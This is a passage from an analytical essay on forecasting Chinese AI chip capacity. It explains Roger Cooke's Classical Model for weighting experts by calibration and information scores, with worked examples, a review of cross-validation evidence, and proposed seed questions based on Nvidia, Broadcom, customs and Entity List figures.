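Analysts from CNAS and ChinaTalk also commented on Epoch AI's report. Such comments can catch mistakes, but they can also lead the groups to share assumptions. Epoch AI notes that its median is well inside the other groups' intervals, and that their medians are inside its own interval. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the groups had started from different data.

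Nobody has measured the correlation between these errors, so 0.8 is only an illustration. If the correlation were 0.5, the three estimates would carry as much information as 1.5 independent ones. The true correlation may be lower than 0.8 because Epoch AI relies more on its case list than on the reseller estimate. Its later customs comparison is even more independent because it doesn't use counts of sellers.

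### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the Classical Model to test experts before relying on them. Each expert answers the questions of interest and several seed questions, whose answers the organiser already knows or soon will. The organiser then weights each expert according to their results on the seed questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that officials used the method during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and that other studies have applied it to public health and earthquake safety.

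For every question, the expert gives a median and a 90% interval. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and the shares actually observed over N seed questions s₁ to s₄. The gap between them is:

I(s, p) = s₁ × ln(s₁ ÷ p₁) + s₂ × ln(s₂ ÷ p₂) + s₃ × ln(s₃ ÷ p₃) + s₄ × ln(s₄ ÷ p₄)

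A range with no answers adds nothing to the sum. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2 × N × I(s, p))

Here χ² follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is commonly used to test whether counts fit expected shares. The approximation is rough when there are few questions.

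Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions. Three of the true answers fall below the 5% mark, three between that mark and the median, two between the median and the 95% mark, and two above it. The observed shares are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, so:

I(s, p) = 0.538 − 0.122 − 0.162 + 0.277 = 0.531

Multiplying by 2 × 10 gives 10.6, and the chance of a chi-squared value at least that large is about 0.014. The table compares this expert with three others.

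| True answers in each range | Calibration | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | Well calibrated |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | Well calibrated, or slightly too cautious |
| 0, 1, 8, 1 | 0.055 | Estimates usually too low |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.014 | Intervals too narrow |

The last expert's 90% intervals contained only half of the ten answers. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the intervals should have been about 2.4 times as wide. Intervals for compute should be widened on a logarithmic scale, so for a forecast of 4 million H100-equivalents, an interval of 2 million to 9 million would become 0.7 million to 29 million. Ten questions are too few to justify exactly that correction, but enough to show that the original interval deserves little trust.

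Calibration alone would reward an expert for giving uselessly wide intervals, so Cooke also measures information. For each question, the organiser chooses a background range a little wider than all the experts' intervals. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this background range that the expert's three numbers mark off, the information score is:

information = p₁ × ln(p₁ ÷ r₁) + p₂ × ln(p₂ ÷ r₂) + p₃ × ln(p₃ ÷ r₃) + p₄ × ln(p₄ ÷ r₄)

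Suppose the question is Nvidia's sales to China next quarter and the background range is $0 to $10 billion. An expert gives $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These estimates split the range into shares of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which gives an information score of 0.88. Another expert who gives $0.5 billion, $4 billion and $9 billion scores 0.03. The score doesn't depend on the true answer, so an expert can score high and be wrong.

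Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their average information score. Experts whose calibration is below a chosen cutoff get no weight. For example, an expert with a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.5 gets 0.415, while an expert with a calibration score of 0.014 and an information score of 2.0 gets 0.028. The first would have 94% of the two experts' combined weight, because calibration scores differ much more than information scores. The organiser then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

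### Does the weighting work?

In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) reviewed 33 applications of the method from 2006 to March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. This is a reason to doubt any untested expert's interval, although these experts worked in other fields and chip analysts may do better or worse.

The combined forecasts did better than most of the individual experts. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of the 33 studies. But that comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours the performance-weighted forecast.

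A fairer test, called cross-validation, sets the weights on some of the seed questions and checks them on the rest. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) discusses several attempts by other researchers to do this after Delft published its data in 2008. Some of these attempts used every possible split. Ten questions can be split in 1,022 ways, some of which set the weights on a single question. Colson and Cooke instead used 80% of the questions to set the weights. For ten questions, that gives 45 possible splits, each with two questions left for the test.

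On this test, performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, where the score is calibration multiplied by information. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would have about a one in a thousand chance of occurring. Performance weighting's advantage came from narrower distributions, while the equally weighted forecasts were better calibrated on questions not used to set the weights. Someone deciding how much spare capacity to build might therefore prefer equal weights, because too narrow an interval could be costly.

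Equal weights are also simpler and don't depend on a small number of seed questions. An expert can do well on ten questions by luck, and if a method then gives this expert nearly all the weight, it loses the benefit of averaging out different people's errors. Suppose three experts' errors are independent. Relying only on the best one beats a simple average of all three only if that expert's typical error is less than half that of the other two. Ten questions are often too few to establish a gap that large. When the experts share most of their errors, averaging helps less and picking the best one makes more sense.

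Cooke developed the method and is an author of all these studies, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. A sensible compromise for a new panel on chips would be to publish both combinations and see which does better.

### Seed questions for chip forecasts

An organiser could assemble seed questions on chips from numbers that companies and governments publish regularly.

| Seed question | Source of the answer | What it tests |
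|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Hopper sales to China next quarter | Nvidia's quarterly report | How licences and Chinese import limits work in practice |
| Nvidia's sales next quarter to customers with headquarters in China | Nvidia's quarterly report | Chinese companies' demand, including abroad |
| Broadcom's revenue from AI chips next quarter | Broadcom's accounts | Supply of chips other than Nvidia's |
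| CXMT's revenue next quarter | CXMT's accounts | Chinese memory production |
| China's server imports from Malaysia over six months | Chinese customs records | Trade routes |
| Chinese organisations that BIS adds to the Entity List over six months | Federal Register | Routine American enforcement |

The four quarterly questions and two half-yearly ones would produce ten answers in six months, enough for a first calibration score. Seed questions also have to be hard enough to distinguish more accurate experts from less accurate ones. A question about Hopper sales to China would not do that now, because Nvidia's H200 shipments there are halted and nearly every expert would predict sales close to zero. It would become useful again if shipments resumed.

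Cooke's calibration formula assumes that errors on different questions are independent, which they wouldn't be here. If Beijing suddenly opened its market, Hopper sales and server imports could both rise above the experts' 95th-percentile estimates, and the formula would count one surprise as two failures. The organiser could reduce this problem by asking about different companies and countries, or by including obscure past figures that the experts are unlikely to remember.

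Experts who do well on these questions might not predict policy well. Next quarter's sales depend heavily on orders and factory output that are already fixed, and Nvidia publishes its own revenue forecast, so an expert could score well by adjusting that forecast slightly. Experts have no such company forecast to start from when predicting whether the United States will license Blackwell chips in 2028. The Entity List question is closer to policy, but it mostly tests whether someone can predict a routine process. The rule on remote access came through a different process, and a forecaster with an excellent record on list additions might have given it a very low probability.

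In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their beliefs about risks by 2100. Short-term accuracy may still be useful for long-term forecasts, since nobody yet knows whose beliefs about 2100 are right, but picking the most accurate participants wouldn't have settled the disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument hardly changed either side's views.

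It would therefore be better to test the two skills separately. Williams points out that the tournament asked for overall estimates, which forced participants to guess which policies governments would adopt. He suggests asking for forecasts under each policy instead. A chip specialist with a good calibration score could estimate China's compute with and without H200 imports, and people with a record on political questions could estimate the chance of those imports. Suppose the specialist expects 1 million H100-equivalents with the imports and 400,000 without them. If the specialist puts the chance of imports at 70%, the average forecast is 820,000. If the political forecasters put it at 30%, the average is 580,000, and the specialist's score on the seed questions is no reason to prefer the higher number.
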